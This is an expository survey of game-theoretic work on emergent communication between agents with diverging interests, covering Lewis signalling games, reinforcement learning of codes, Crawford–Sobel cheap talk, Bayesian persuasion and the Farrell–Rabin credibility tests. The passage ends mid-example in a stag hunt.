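# Emergent communication among learning agents with diverging interests, and whether it stabilises without commitment

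## Signalling conventions, cheap talk and commitment

Emergent communication is the development of a shared code among agents that began without one. The agents can be animals, people, computer programs or the players in a mathematical model. One agent knows something, another has to act, and over many encounters an arbitrary sound or symbol comes to carry information from the first to the second. Philosophers took up the subject to understand how words could get meanings before there was any language in which to agree on them. Biologists study the same process in animal signals, economists in markets where one side knows more than the other, and computer scientists in neural networks and agents built on large language models.

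Much of the basic theory concerns agents that want the same outcome. When their interests diverge, an agent that knows something can gain by misleading the agent that acts, and the agent that acts can protect itself by ignoring the messages. It is far from obvious that a code can survive this if nothing commits the speaker to what it says. The case of shared interests supplies the vocabulary for that problem, but it is also harder than it looks.

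### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis published the standard signalling model in 1969 to answer a puzzle about circularity. People seem to fix the meanings of words by agreement, but they already need a language to reach an agreement. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) traces this objection to W. V. Quine and, in an older form, to Rousseau. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement, because repeated dealings without words may be enough to establish it.

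His game has two players. The *sender* sees the state of the world and sends a message. The *receiver* sees the message but not the state, and chooses an act. The smallest version has two equally likely states (1 and 2), two messages (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2). Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and nothing otherwise. The messages have no meaning at the start.

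Each player has four possible strategies, including those that ignore what the player has seen. The table gives the average payoff, which is the same for both players.

| Sender's strategy | Receiver: act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Receiver: act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
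| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells with a 1 are the *signalling systems*, in which each state has its own message and each message leads to the act that fits that state. Both are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

The four cells at the bottom right are equilibria as well, though bad ones. The sender *pools*, sending the same message in both states, and the receiver does the same thing whatever it hears. Given a receiver that ignores messages, the sender has no reason to start distinguishing states, and given a sender that does not distinguish them, the receiver has no reason to start listening. Theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. A sender that picks its message by tossing a coin gives another example. None of these is strict, since a player who wanders off loses nothing. (The remaining ½ cells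 are not equilibria at all. If the receiver is following a code and the sender always says A, the sender gains by joining in.)

A signalling system is a *convention*, meaning one of several possible regularities in behaviour that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do. If the receiver reads A as "state 1", the sender does worse by using A for anything else, but the code with the letters swapped would have worked just as well. Huttegger shows that in games of this type, with as many messages and acts as states, the signalling systems are exactly the strict equilibria among pure strategies. Driving on a particular side of the road is also a convention, as is a name for an object that a population of language-model agents happens to settle on.

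The table doesn't show how two players would reach one of the good cells. The two codes are symmetrical, so there is no reason to start with either. Lewis relied on common knowledge (each player knows the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on) to keep a convention in place, and on salience to get it started. For example, a scarecrow sunk to the chest in quicksand is a fairly self-explanatory warning. Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, finds both answers inadequate. Common knowledge of that depth may itself require communication, and a scarecrow only works on people who already see it as standing for a person. The solution is to assume less about what the players know and understand.

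### Learning a code by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives payoffs, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought high payoffs. It learns from payoffs alone, without being shown the right answer or needing a theory of the situation, and it may not even have information that another player exists. In the simplest form, each action has a weight. The agent picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, then adds the payoff it receives to that weight. Psychologists call the proportional choice rule Herrnstein's matching law. As the weights grow, each new payoff shifts the probabilities less, so learning slows. Neural-network agents have millions of adjustable numbers instead of a list of weights, but they also learn by making rewarded behaviour more probable.

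*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, describes the idea in terms of urns. The sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each message, starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the state or message it has just seen, does what the ball indicates, and puts the ball back. If the act fits the state, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. Otherwise, the urns stay the same.

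Here is how four rounds might go. The fractions are the chances of each draw at that moment.

| Round | State | Message drawn | Act drawn | Outcome | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | success | 0.514 |
| 2 | 1 | A (1/2) | 2 (2/3) | failure | 0.514 |
| 3 | 1 | B (1/2) | 1 (1/2) | success | 0.556 |
| 4 | 2 | A (2/3) | 2 (2/3) | success | 0.587 |

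The players' chance of success began at exactly 0.5. They succeeded in round 1 by luck, which left two A balls and one B in the sender's urn for state 2, and two balls for act 2 and one for act 1 in the receiver's urn for message A. The extra balls made failure more likely in round 2, when the sender sent A again but in state 1, and success more likely in round 4. After round 4, the sender's urn for state 2 held three A balls and one B, so a code was forming in which A stands for state 2. If the sender had drawn B in the first successful round, the players would probably have been moving towards the opposite code, in which B stands for state 2.

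Argiento and colleagues prove that, if the states are equally likely, the share of successful rounds under this process tends to 1 with probability 1. Each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability one half. Different starting contents change the odds between the two systems, but the share of successful rounds still tends to 1.

The reason lies in a single quantity, Q = x1A·x2B − x1B·x2A, where x1A is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and x1B, x2A and x2B are defined the same way. When Q is zero, the proportion of A to B is the same in both urns, so the message carries no information about the state. The chance of success in the next round is ½ + Q²/2D, where D is a positive number computed from the same shares, so this chance never falls below one half. When Q is not zero, learning on average pushes it further from zero. A process could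 in principle stay at zero, but a chance success moves it away and reinforcement then pushes it further in the same direction. Most of the work in the proof concerns the edges of the space, where the randomness dies away and a process might conceivably get stuck.

Convergence "with probability 1" is a statement about the long run, and it can take a long time. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game a thousand times for a million plays each. Three runs still had a success rate under 0.8 at the end, although they too approached a signalling system when he let them continue. A learning process that has produced no code after a fixed time may therefore still produce one later.

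### Where learning stops short

The theorem covers a very special case. Barrett found that 9.6% of runs failed to reach a signalling system with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts. The figure was 21.9% with four of each and 59.4% with eight. He describes a failure as a final success rate below 0.8, but the eight-state figure matches the share of runs below 0.875 in his finer breakdown, so the three figures may not use quite the same cut-off, though the failure rate rises steeply either way.

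These runs ended in *partial pooling*, where a code separates some states and lumps others together, rather than in babbling. In one of Barrett's three-state runs, the sender used two different messages for the first state, about 56% and 44% of the time, and a single message for both of the others. On receiving that shared message, the receiver guessed one state 62% of the time and the other 38%. It was right in about two thirds of all rounds. Neither player could improve the result alone. If the sender started using one of the first state's two messages for another state, the receiver would still take it to mean the first state.

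More practice does not seem to fix this. In the four-state game, Barrett extended some runs to a hundred million plays, and 19 out of 100 still fell short. Argiento and colleagues had suspected that such outcomes might only reflect slow convergence, and left the question open. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) settled it for any number of states and messages in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. The expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to the maximum. Learning can end, with positive probability, in any code where every message and every state is in use and no synonym has more than one meaning.

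Unequal states do more damage. Barrett gave the three-state game a common state and two rarer ones, a hundred runs for each setting:

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs reaching a signalling system |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, 37 runs ended with a success rate of 0.8, which is exactly what a receiver gets by ignoring every message and always guessing the common state. Barrett takes his results to suggest that more or less efficient languages always evolve under urn learning. That may be true relative to random guessing, but in those 37 runs the agents did no better than they could have without messages.

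Signalling is no longer guaranteed to emerge in the two-state game when the states are not equally likely, according to simulations that Argiento and colleagues mention. Skyrms explains why in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, using a model of evolving populations. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time and receivers always choose act 1, so they succeed 90% of the time. If half the senders always say A and half always say B, a newcomer who tries to interpret messages will be right only half the time, so listening dies out before it can spread. A small rate of random mutation restores signalling as long as the more common state has a probability below roughly 0.78, at least when senders and receivers mutate equally often. High stakes can also compensate for a state's rarity, which is presumably why animals have alarm calls for predators they seldom meet.

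Several small changes make partial pooling less common. One spare message cut the failure rate of Barrett's three-state game from 12% to 1.5% in runs made for that comparison. In the four-state game, removing a ball after each failure as well as adding one after each success raised the share of good runs from 78% to 99%, because it lets the players unlearn bad habits. With eight states the same penalty was much too harsh, and a milder one did best. Populations behave somewhat differently from pairs. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) considers a finite group whose members mostly copy whoever is doing best and very occasionally mutate. As mutation becomes rarer, the group spends almost all its time using a fully efficient code, but over long stretches it drifts from one efficient code to another.

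The newest result in this line, from *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026), applies whether or not interests agree. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler tested gradient-based algorithms used in machine learning, including PPO, a common method for training neural-network agents. The algorithms converged reliably to strict equilibria in most of the two-state games, but usually failed to converge where the only equilibrium required a player to randomise. Two families of algorithm also provably converge to an equilibrium from nearby starting points if the equilibrium is strict and gives every state its own message.

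This fits the Lewis game, where the signalling systems are strict equilibria and babbling is not. But learners can also stop at equilibria that are not strict. Urn learners regularly stop at partial pooling, which needs at least three states, so experiments with two states could not have shown it. A strict equilibrium also need not be informative. When the sender pooled in a game's only equilibrium, the algorithms of Sahitaj and colleagues converged to it just as reliably.

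### Cheap talk and commitment

Lewis's messages are what economists call *cheap talk*. Sending them does not directly affect payoffs, they bind nobody, and no third party can verify them. A sender in Lewis's game could lie without being punished, but has no reason to, because misleading the receiver lowers both players' payoffs equally. Honesty in the game therefore depends entirely on common interest, and cheap talk has no other way to keep the sender honest without it.

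Giving up each of the three properties has a different result. Giving up the first produces costly signalling. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues) introduces the subject with the best-known example, in which employers cannot see how able a job applicant is but can infer it from a qualification that only able applicants can afford to acquire. The applicant has promised nothing, and the message is reliable because its cost deters less able applicants from sending it.

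A *commitment mechanism* ties an agent to its message or to a policy it has announced. A buyer who makes a binding bid has to pay it. A contract can penalise a broken promise. A seller who arranges in advance for an inspector to publish every test result cannot later hide the bad ones. In each case, something outside the message limits what the agent can do afterwards, and other agents can plan around that limit.

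Habit can look much like commitment. In one of Barrett's successful runs, the sender's urn for a certain state ended up with 333,688 balls for one message and five for the other two combined. If the payoffs changed to favour lying, this sender would still tell the truth for a very long time. Huttegger and colleagues note that other players could exploit such inertia in certain games. But inertia guarantees nothing, since the learner remains free to change and eventually will. A *stable convention* therefore has to be an informative code that persists while the agents go on learning and that neither side would gain by leaving, not just a code that nobody has abandoned yet. The signalling systems of the Lewis game meet this definition without any commitment.

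Cheap talk also comes in two easily confused kinds. One kind reports something the sender knows and the receiver does not, such as "the state is 1" or "this car has never been in an accident". The fact is already settled, so the sender has nothing further to do, but the receiver has to work out what a sender with those interests would have said in each possible state. An equilibrium message can convey less as the *bias* grows, where the bias is the distance between the acts the sender and receiver want in the same state.

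A message can also announce what the sender means to do, such as "I will go to the opera" or "I will cooperate", even when there is no hidden fact to report. The receiver then has to judge whether the sender will still want to do it when the time comes. Two people who would rather spend the evening together than apart have good reason to believe each other about the opera, even if one of them would have preferred football. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate has no force in equilibrium. A mechanism that makes reports honest may not make promises credible, and vice versa.

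### Information, stability and gain

The claim that communication has emerged between agents with different interests can mean at least three things: that information passes from sender to receiver, that the code stabilises, or that both sides are better off than they would be without communication. All three occur together in the two-state Lewis game, so it is tempting to measure one and assume the other two.

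The usual measure of whether information passes is *mutual information*, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the state s and the act a, it is the sum over all pairs of p(s,a) · log₂[p(s,a) / (p(s)·p(a))]. The fraction compares how often a state and an act occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

If two states are equally likely and a receiver picks the fitting act three times out of four in each, the two matching state-act pairs each have probability 3/8 and the two mismatched pairs each have probability 1/8. If states and acts were unrelated, every pair would have probability 1/4. The mutual information between states and acts is therefore 2 · 3/8 · log₂(1.5) + 2 · 1/8 · log₂(0.5), which is about 0.44 − 0.25, or 0.19 bits. A signalling system would give 1 bit, the maximum, and babbling would give 0. The receiver's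 75% accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, but it yields less than a fifth of the maximum information.

High mutual information between state and act shows only that the receiver's behaviour depends on what the sender saw. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) describes players who have miscoordinated so that the receiver always chooses the wrong act. The act then reveals the state perfectly, so mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit, but both players earn nothing. Skyrms hesitates to say that anything has been successfully transmitted in such a case.

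Messages can also carry information when senders and receivers never settle on a code. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game in which the interests of sender and receiver are completely opposed, and no equilibrium involves signalling. Yet in a standard model of two evolving populations, the players never reach equilibrium. Senders keep changing what their messages indicate, receivers keep adapting, and the messages carry information to varying degrees. A single measurement taken during this process could easily be mistaken for evidence of a working code. A receiver can also settle into stable behaviour without learning anything from messages, for example by always betting on a state that has 90% probability.

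Whether both players gain from communication depends on what they would have got without it. A perfect code raises both players' payoffs from 0.5 to 1 when two states are equally likely, but only from 0.9 to 1 when one state has probability 0.9. When interests differ, each player's payoff has to be compared separately, because one player may end up worse off than without communication. Information transfer with this result is called *manipulation*. In an equilibrium of a game like Lewis's, the receiver cannot be made worse off, because it can always ignore the message. A receiver that is still learning can lose, however, while it continues to trust a message that the sender has started to use differently.

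## Equilibrium theory of messages about private information

Senders and receivers often share some interests but not others. Suppose a department head knows how much money her project needs, and a finance director has to set its budget. Both want the project to have enough, but the head would always like a little more than it needs, so she has some reason to tell the truth and some reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They worked out how much a sender can convey in equilibrium when the messages are cheap talk.

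### Why exact reports fail

In the simplest version of the model, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees t and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an act a, which is also a number. Their payoffs are:

- Receiver: −(a − t)²
- Sender: −(a − t − b)²

Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the act taken and the act that player wants. The receiver wants a = t and the sender wants a = t + b, where the bias b is the same in every state and known to both players. If the numbers are budgets in millions of pounds and b = 1/20, the head always wants £50,000 more than the project needs.

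Suppose she reports the exact figure and the director believes her. A project that needs £300,000 then gets £300,000, but she would prefer £350,000 and can get it by reporting that figure instead. If the director learns to subtract £50,000 from every report, she has a reason to add another £50,000. So a code with a separate message for every state cannot be an equilibrium, however small the bias.

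Vaguer messages can survive in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show, under fairly general assumptions, that the sender then reports only which of several intervals contains the state. The intervals arise because the act she wants rises with the state. If she prefers the larger of two budgets when the project needs £300,000, she also prefers it when the project needs £400,000, so the states in which she sends a given message form an interval. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

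### How many intervals a bias allows

The cut-offs t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1 divide the possible states into N intervals. A receiver who hears that the state lies between two neighbouring cut-offs does best by choosing the midpoint, because all the values in between are equally likely and the loss is the square of the error.

At a cut-off, the sender has to be indifferent between the messages on either side. If she strictly preferred the higher one, she would also prefer it in states just below the cut-off, and the cut-off would be in the wrong place. She is indifferent when the act she wants, tᵢ + b, is halfway between the two acts she can bring about:

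tᵢ + b = ½ · [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging this gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. The sender is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so a claim that the state is low is more believable and can be more precise. If the lowest interval has length w, the lengths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on. They have to add up to 1:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

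Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if **2N(N − 1)b < 1**.

For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval then has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the next two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. At the lower cut-off, the head wants a budget of about 0.183. The two adjacent intervals lead to budgets of about 0.067 and 0.3, each about 0.117 away, so she is indifferent between them, as required.

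Equilibria with one and two intervals also exist at the same bias, and the table compares all three. Mutual information is measured between the state and the act, and a player's loss is the average squared distance between the act taken and the act that player wanted.

| Intervals | Cut-offs | Receiver's acts | Mutual information | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.083 | 0.086 |
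| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.97 bits | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.3, 0.73 | 1.40 bits | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The sender's average loss is always b² (here 0.0025) more than the receiver's, so both do best on average with the finest code. Crawford and Sobel prove a more general version of this under further assumptions. The result holds only before the sender has seen the state, and in some states she would do better with babbling. For example, when the project needs exactly £500,000, the head wants £550,000. The three-interval code gets her £733,000, whereas babbling would get her £500,000.

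The number of possible intervals falls quickly as the bias grows. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need a bias below 1/12, and ten need a bias below 1/180. At 1/4 and above, only babbling is left. A sender in the lowest state, 0, with a bias of 1/4 wants the receiver to choose 1/4. The receiver chooses 0 if she admits the state and 1/2 if she says nothing useful, and both are equally far from what she wants. With any larger bias she would rather conceal even the lowest state, so the receiver has no reason to believe a low message.

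The number of available words does not appear in the formula. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies this to machine learning. If two agents have partly conflicting rewards, bringing those rewards closer together creates an equilibrium with finer messages, but giving the agents a wider channel does not.

### Why babbling never goes away

Babbling is an equilibrium here for the same reason as in the Lewis game. That reason does not depend on b, so the equilibrium exists at every bias, including zero. In it, the receiver always chooses 1/2.

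The inequality therefore sets only an upper limit on how much information players can communicate in equilibrium, so a bias of 1/20 is compatible with 1.40 bits or with none. Crawford and Sobel find that the receiver does better as preferences converge, but only by assuming that the players coordinate on the finest equilibrium. Their theory does not explain how players would find it. Two learning agents with nearly identical interests could end up babbling without contradicting the theory.

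The limit also does not apply to agents that never reach an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) simulated a biased sender that learned by trial and error in a version of this game. Its code never settled, yet both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. That may be right about any particular code, but it is too strong as a limit on how much information agents can convey.

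### Common interest in randomly generated games

In the Crawford–Sobel model, states and acts lie on a line, and the sender's preferred act is the same distance and direction from the receiver's in every state. In other games, the players might agree completely in one state and want opposite things in another, so no single distance describes their conflict.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, devised a cruder measure that works in such games. Their common interest score, C, compares how the sender and receiver rank the possible acts in each state. With three acts there are three pairs to compare. The score depends on how many pairs the players rank in opposite orders, averaged over the states and rescaled so that 1 means identical rankings everywhere and 0 means completely reversed rankings everywhere. Here are the rankings, from best to worst, in one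 of their example games:

| State | Sender's ranking of acts | Receiver's ranking of acts | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 |

The players disagree about five pairs out of nine, so C = 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated random games with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, drawing each payoff from the whole numbers 0 to 99. They used a standard algorithm to search 1,500 games at each level of common interest (C) for Nash equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. The algorithm can miss equilibria, so their counts may be too low.

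The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium rose at every step from C = 0 to C = 1. It was small at C = 0 and still below 100% at C = 1. In about one in nine games with identical rankings, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver can choose it without needing a message.

C is a less reliable guide to any single game. The most information that any equilibrium carried also rose with C, but it was already quite high at the lowest levels, and some games with a high C had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits. Much depends on how far each player's best act changes with the state. A receiver whose best act hardly changes has little need for the sender's information. A sender who would like the same act every time may still face a receiver who wants to adapt to the state, and they can sometimes reach a compromise in which information passes.

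### An informative equilibrium between opponents

A few games in the sample had informative equilibria even though C = 0, meaning that sender and receiver ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simpler example of the same kind. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
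| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the informative equilibrium, the sender sends A in state 1, B in state 3, and either message with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to A with act 1. It responds to B with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

When the receiver hears A, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. Act 3 is the receiver's best choice in state 1 but gives it nothing in state 2. After A, the receiver's average payoff is 4.67 from act 1, 4 from act 3 and 2 from act 2, so it chooses act 1. Because A could also mean state 2, the receiver does not exploit the sender in state 1.

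The sender cannot gain by changing its messages either. In state 1 it gets 5 by sending A and would average 4 by sending B. In states 2 and 3 it averages 2 whichever message it sends.

The mutual information between states and acts is 0.67 bits, out of a possible 1.58 with three equally likely states. But the equilibrium is very fragile. When the receiver hears B, all three acts have an average payoff of 2, so it could start answering B with act 1 without lowering its average payoff. It would then choose act 1 every time, and the mutual information would drop to zero. The receiver would have no incentive to go back to its old mixture.

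Neither player benefits from the code, even though it conveys information in equilibrium. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, suggest a natural baseline, which is what each player would get if the receiver chose its best act without listening. Here that is act 1, which gives the sender an average of 3 and the receiver an average of 3.33. The informative equilibrium gives them exactly the same averages.

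C = 0 arguably does not mean complete conflict, because C is based only on rankings. It ignores that act 1 in state 1, which is second best for both players, is almost as good as their favourites. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore tried a stricter measure that also compares each payoff with the player's average for that state. They still found informative equilibria where this measure was zero, and some of those in their wider set of games were less fragile than this one. They do not claim that such equilibria exist when the players' payoffs always sum to the same total, so that one player's gain is the other's loss.

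All the informative equilibria that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found at zero common interest, on either measure, require both players to randomise. Learning agents may struggle to reach such equilibria, since the gradient-based algorithms of Sahitaj and colleagues usually failed to converge when a game's only equilibrium required randomising. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also warn that evolution may not find their equilibria easily, a question that a follow-up study of evolving populations addresses.

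### What commitment adds

The same conflict of interest can have a very different outcome if the sender can commit to a way of reporting before learning the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

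Under cheap talk, the prosecutor knows the truth and can say anything, so he always makes whichever statement gives him the best chance of a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. For that chance to be above zero, every statement he makes would have to leave the judge at least 50% sure of guilt. But her beliefs must average 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty, so no statement can persuade her to convict and she acquits everyone.

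Now suppose the prosecutor does not know the truth but can design an investigation. The judge knows the design, and the law requires him to report the result whatever it is. His best design always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and also gives it for three sevenths of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 30 people from each group get the result "guilty". The probability of guilt after that result is exactly one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. A slightly lower rate of false results would give her a positive reason to.)

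| Arrangement | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Investigation that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Commitment raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, although the judge is fully rational and knows what the prosecutor is trying to do. It works because the prosecutor cannot change the result afterwards. In the 40 cases where the result is "innocent", he would prefer to report "guilty". If he could, a "guilty" report would no longer persuade the judge, who would go back to acquitting everyone. Commitment also removes the babbling problem, since the announced design fixes what each result means.

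The judge is right 70 times out of 100, just as she would be if she acquitted everyone without listening. This is not quite manipulation, because listening does not leave her worse off, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with this kind of commitment gains at least as much as it could in any other communication game with the same preferences. Full commitment is therefore a useful benchmark for the sender's gains, but not for the receiver's.

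Commitment can also help both sides. The department head with a bias of 1/20 has an average loss of 0.018 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. If she could commit to reporting the exact figure, her loss would fall to b², or 0.0025, and the director's would fall to zero. With a bias of 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the same commitment would cut her loss from 0.146 to 0.0625. She would gladly give up the freedom to exaggerate, because the director allows for her exaggeration anyway and his uncertainty increases her loss too.

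Even a sender who can commit may prefer to reveal nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who can commission a public study of the best policy. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme one. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and with no study if it has less than half. The extremeness of the fixed policy makes no difference. In their model, closer preferences do not always lead the sender to reveal more, because a sender who needs to influence the receiver less may be able to do so by revealing less.

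Real commitments of this kind include a school's grading policy and the public registration of a drug trial before it begins. In the prosecutor's case, the United States Supreme Court has ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Many commitments are less reliable. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that publishes its official report with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever a political leader wants. A firm reading the report cannot tell which version it has. The model reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's full commitment when the official report is always published, and to cheap talk when it never is.

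### Making lies expensive

Costly signalling, such as a job applicant's qualification, works without commitment because the signal costs some senders more than others. Suppose that an employer's belief in an applicant's ability is worth 10 to the applicant, and that a qualification costs an able applicant 6 and a less able one 12. Only the able applicant gains by getting it, so the employer can trust it. If it cost both of them 6, both would get it and it would reveal nothing.

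Lying itself can also be costly, as in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009), where senders are penalised for reports far from the truth. In models of verifiable disclosure, senders cannot lie but can still withhold information.

The disadvantage of costly signals is that honest senders may have to keep paying for them. The able applicant spends 6 to gain 10, and would have kept all 10 if the employer could have believed her without the signal. The cost need not always be so high. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez cite a model by Zollman and colleagues in which very small differences in cost are enough to keep signals partly honest, provided some senders and receivers randomise.

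## Theory of messages about intended actions

When a message announces an intention instead of reporting a fact, the listener's reaction can change what the speaker wants to do. Economists usually study such messages by adding a round of cheap talk before a game in which two players act without seeing each other's choices.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use two tests to decide whether a listener should believe an announcement such as "I will cooperate".

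- It is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it.
- It is *self-signalling* if she wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and does not want this when it is false.

An announcement is self-committing exactly when the announced act and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium of the game without talk. It is self-signalling if a speaker who had already decided to do something else would not want to make it. Farrell and Rabin consider a message with both properties highly credible.

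The tests also assume that the players share a rich language, so a listener may doubt a message but will always understand it. This is reasonable for two English speakers, but not for agents still inventing a code, for whom "I will cooperate" is at first just another arbitrary symbol. For such agents, the tests show whether a code for intentions would be credible once it existed, but not how it could arise.

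### Pure coordination

In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together. The town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the station. In this table and those below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Susan / Roberto | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Restaurant 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
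| Restaurant 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Station | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Susan says she is going to Restaurant 2. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were really going to Restaurant 3, she would not want him to believe her, because she would then eat alone. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto has no reason to doubt it.

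Talk can even improve on an existing convention. Suppose everyone in town knows that people who forgot to arrange a meeting place go to the station. Neither Susan nor Roberto gains by going elsewhere alone, so the convention holds, but each receives a payoff of 1 when they could each receive 3 by exchanging a single sentence.

### Battle of the sexes

Pat and Chris would rather spend the evening together than apart, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight.

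| Pat / Chris | Opera | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If only Pat can speak, "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests. Chris believes it and goes too, although the outcome favours Pat. If both speak at once and name different places, they still haven't agreed where to go, even though each message would be credible on its own.

Without talk, the game has an equilibrium in which each player goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time. They meet on 44% of evenings, for an average payoff of 0.67 each. Suppose the players first name a place simultaneously, go there if they named the same one, and otherwise play as before. In the corresponding equilibrium, each names their own favourite four times out of five. They meet on 62% of evenings and average 0.93 each, which is less than the 1 that a player gets by going along with the other.

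Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found the same pattern among firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Cheap talk helped the firms coordinate, but could not do so completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. More talk helps, and with a second round Pat and Chris would average 0.996. Farrell and Rabin cite a general result by Rabin that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least their payoff in the other player's favourite equilibrium, which here is 1.

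A fixed rule about who decides would avoid the argument. The players could also simulate a coin toss by talking. Each says "odd" or "even", and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. If one of them picks at random, the other cannot change the odds, and both get an average payoff of 1.5. Farrell and Rabin doubt that players would do this without prompting, since each is more likely to argue for their own favourite.

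### Aumann's stag hunt

*Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) contains an example in which the two tests give different results. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, decide separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch rabbits alone.

| Artemis / Calliope | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

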